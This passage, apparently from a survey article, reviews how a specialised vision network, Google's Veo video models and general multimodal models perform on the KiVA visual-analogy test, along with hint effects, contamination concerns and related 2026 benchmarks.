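That second-placed entry is the specially trained network that scored 100% on the basic test. Its developer, jsalvasoler, is Joan Salvà Soler of the company H2O.ai, and Salvà Soler (2025), in *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA Challenge*, explains how it works. The network has 22.7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny next to a general model. It solves a trial in four steps:

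1. It starts from separate pictures, so a program first has to cut up the stitched image of the trial.
2. It takes the two pictures of the example together and divides each into 196 small squares. All 392 squares go through a vision transformer, a type of network in which every square can draw on information from every other. The output is a vector of 512 numbers that represents the change from the first picture to the second.
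3. It does the same for each of the three candidate pairs.
4. It chooses the candidate whose vector points in the direction closest to that of the example's vector.

The second step matters most because the network processes both pictures together, so it can compare the same spot before and after the change. Salvà Soler found that a simpler method, which turns each picture into a vector separately and subtracts one from the other, missed too much of the visual detail.

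In training, the network gets a penalty whenever a wrong candidate comes too close to the right one. If *s* is the similarity between a candidate's vector and the example's, the penalty for each wrong candidate is

max(0, 0.05 − (*s*<sub>right</sub> − *s*<sub>wrong</sub>)).

The loss is zero once the right candidate leads by at least 0.05. Salvà Soler started with a transformer already trained on ordinary images, then trained it for 20 rounds of 65,536 examples each. In each round, 2,752 examples came from the official training set, and KiVA's own code generated the rest during training, about 1.26 million in total.

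On the contest's test set, the network scored 100% at the easy and moderate levels, 95% at the difficult level and 95.9% overall, so roughly four-fifths of the items must have been difficult. It did worst on combined changes that involved counting.

The perfect score at the moderate level is the more interesting one. A solver that only copies the end state of the example would fail there, so the network must have learned to match changes.

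But this is weak evidence about what general models can do without special training. The network saw over a million examples of the task, and its design has the comparison of one change with another built in. A child or a general model has to work that out from the instructions. The generated examples also followed much the same distribution as the official ones. A kind of change that was absent from training would be a better test of abstraction, but Salvà Soler doesn't report such a test.

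### Drawing the answer instead of choosing it

Google DeepMind tried KiVA on a very different type of system, the video generator. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3, which Google released in July 2025, and its predecessor, Veo 2. Neither had special training for the task. The models were given a starting image of a two-by-two grid with its lower right quarter empty, and a prompt asking for an animation that would fill in the missing object and solve the analogy.

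The researchers used 50 items each for color, size, reflection and rotation, and left out the number items. They made ten videos per item with each system, or 4,000 in all. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify which of KiVA's three options the object in the last frame most resembled, telling it which feature to compare. Its classifications matched the researchers' own more than 88% of the time, though they checked only 25 samples for each kind of change.

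Veo 3 succeeded on color and size but scored below chance (33%) on reflection and rotation. Veo 2 had trouble with all four.

Bad drawings can't explain a score below chance, because when a video ended with no object or the wrong sort of object, the researchers picked one of the three options at random, which pulls the score toward 33%. Taking the majority answer from several videos made the results on reflection and rotation worse, so the errors were systematic. Veo 3 tended to turn or mirror the object along the wrong axis, while Veo 2 usually copied it unchanged.

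Veo 3 thus often got the kind of change right but the details wrong, much like GPT-4V in the original study. It was better at mirroring in a separate test that named the axis, where it had to complete a half-finished pattern on a grid by reflecting it along the vertical axis. With one of the prompts, it got every cell right in at least one frame of the video for 48% of recognizable shapes and 68% of random patterns. This suggests that Veo 3 struggles with KiVA partly because it has to infer the axis from the example, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

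Wiedemer and colleagues regard all their scores as a lower bound because results depend heavily on the prompt. On the mirroring test, scores from the best and worst prompts differed by 40 points for shapes and 64 for random patterns. The team tried only one prompt on KiVA. Veo's interface also uses a language model to rewrite prompts before they reach the video generator, so the scores reflect both models together.

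*Can World Simulators Reason?* (November 2025) shows the same split in Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2. With the same prompt, both solved a color analogy and failed a rotation analogy. These are single showcase examples, so they add only a little evidence.

### General models on 700 trials

Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues at the company CoreThink AI report the most recent KiVA scores for general models in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026). They had built a system for ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, and used KiVA to check whether their method would also work on other tasks.

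The method first searches a list of patterns made for KiVA for the one that explains the example. It then gives the model this pattern along with the pictures when the model answers the three questions. Das and colleagues compared the same models' results with and without the pattern on 700 trials.

| Model | Given | Classification | Specification | Extrapolation | All Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
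| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | pictures only | 99.3 | 81.9 | 87.0 | 76.0 |
| | pictures and hint | 99.0 | 84.0 | 90.0 | 79.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | pictures only | 99.3 | 81.0 | 39.3 | 30.7 |
| | pictures and hint | 99.0 | 82.0 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | pictures only | 96.7 | 65.1 | 54.9 | 35.1 |
| | pictures and hint | 96.0 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 42.0 |

The last column is the one Das and colleagues put in their main text. A trial counts as "All Correct" only if the model gets all three questions right, a much stricter standard than the original study's. A solver that got 90% on each question would score about 73% if its mistakes were independent. Comparing Gemini's 76% on this measure with the children's 81% on the picture question would wrongly suggest that the children were still ahead.

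The comparison is fairer in the extrapolation column, where Gemini's 87% is roughly level with the children's average or slightly above it. This doesn't clearly show that Gemini did better, because the sample of children was small and they did different trials.

Das and colleagues don't break the scores down by domain, but Gemini must have done better on rotation and reflection than GPT-4V, which got about 30% on each in 2024. Those two domains make up five of KiVA's 14 kinds of change. If the 700 trials had the same mix, Gemini would have needed about 64% on them to reach 87% overall, even with perfect scores on color, size and number.

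GPT-4o did about as well on the picture question as GPT-4V had, at 55% against roughly 50%. Claude named the kind of change almost perfectly and correctly said how the object had changed in 81% of trials, as well as Gemini did, but found the right picture in only 39%. It still showed the gap between describing a change and applying it that Yiu and colleagues reported, even though it came out nine months after o1.

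The table also lets readers check whether a correct description went with a correct choice of picture. It did for Gemini, which chose the right picture in about 93% of the trials in which it had answered both verbal questions correctly, and in about 60% of the others. GPT-4o scored around 55% in either case, and Claude did no better after a correct description than after a wrong one. GPT-4o therefore looks like an exception to the link between describing a change and applying it that Yiu and colleagues found in models scoring above chance.

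Das and colleagues allowed three attempts per question, but it is unclear how they scored them. If one right answer out of three had been enough, guessing would have scored about 70% on the picture question. Claude scored 39%, so they probably used a stricter rule.

### What the hints added

The hints raised the All Correct score by 20 points for Claude, 7 for GPT-4o and 3 for Gemini. Claude's gain came almost entirely from the picture question, since its specification score rose by only one point. Stating the rule apparently helped Claude apply a change it could usually describe already. When Yiu and colleagues told the models they tested the rule for number, rotation and reflection, the models still did poorly.

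The hints may not explain all of the improvement. Runs with hints used about 2,400 to 3,100 more tokens per trial, and Das and colleagues did not test the models with the same extra computation but no hint. All the scores with hints are also whole percentages, while most of the others are not. Das and colleagues may have rounded these scores or used a smaller sample, such as 100 trials. Neither possibility would account for Claude's large gain, but Gemini's three-point difference could easily be noise.

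### Might the models have trained on the test?

KiVA's pictures and code are public, and companies rarely disclose exactly what they train on. Das and colleagues say they cannot rule out contamination, meaning that the models trained on the test items. They present their results as evidence that hints help on a second visual test, and make no claim about real-world reasoning.

The risk of contamination differs among the three models. GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, two months before KiVA, though OpenAI updated it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both came out after KiVA. If Claude was trained on the items, it didn't learn much from them, as its score on the picture question shows. Gemini's 87% is the score that contamination could most plausibly have raised.

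KiVA's code could partly solve this problem. A researcher could use it to generate new trials from objects that have never been online, then check whether Gemini scores as well on them. A large drop would suggest that Gemini had memorized the original items. If the score stayed about the same, that would rule out memorization but not training on similar trials, because a company could have used the same code to make training examples, as Salvà Soler did.

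### Related tests from 2026

Papers on newer tests also cite KiVA among recent work on visual analogy. One is *CARV* (2026), which tests analogies that combine several rules. Several of these newer tests cover similar abilities, mostly with models from 2025.

*VisAnalog* (2026) uses natural images instead of KiVA's cut-out toys. The model sees the first three pictures of an analogy and answers a multiple-choice question about the hidden fourth. OpenAI's o3 got 77% right when the change had one step but only 31% when it had four. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 71% to 29%. People fell from 100% to 90%, though the human comparison is meant as a rough check. Scores don't always fall steadily as steps are added. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, got 52% with one step, 40% with two, 43% with three and 52% with four.

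*VisAnalog* also has a control that KiVA lacks. In one condition the model sees the fourth picture, to test whether it can answer the question when it doesn't have to work out the image itself. This helps separate errors of vision from errors of reasoning.

*BabyVision* (2026) tests vision more directly, with 388 questions answered by 16 adults and 11 models. On questions about mirrored patterns, the adults got 89%. Among models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 got 45%, Gemini 3 Pro got 40% and Claude Opus 4.5 got none right. If models struggle this much with mirror images even without an analogy to solve, poor vision becomes a more likely explanation for their mistakes on KiVA's reflections.

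*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) extends the comparison with children to several areas of cognition. It points out that researchers often turn children's picture tasks into text before giving them to a model. In tests of whether someone understands another person's beliefs, for example, children usually get a picture book, while language models get a written story. KiVA avoids this problem for its main question, since children and models choose among the same pictures.

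The newest of these tests, *ARCANA* (2026), came out in October and compares GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with people. Gemini did better on analogies about animals, while GPT-5.2 did better on several that need more exact manipulation, such as cutting a three-dimensional object. *ARCANA* measures accuracy differently for people and models, so its figures can't show whether people or models did better.
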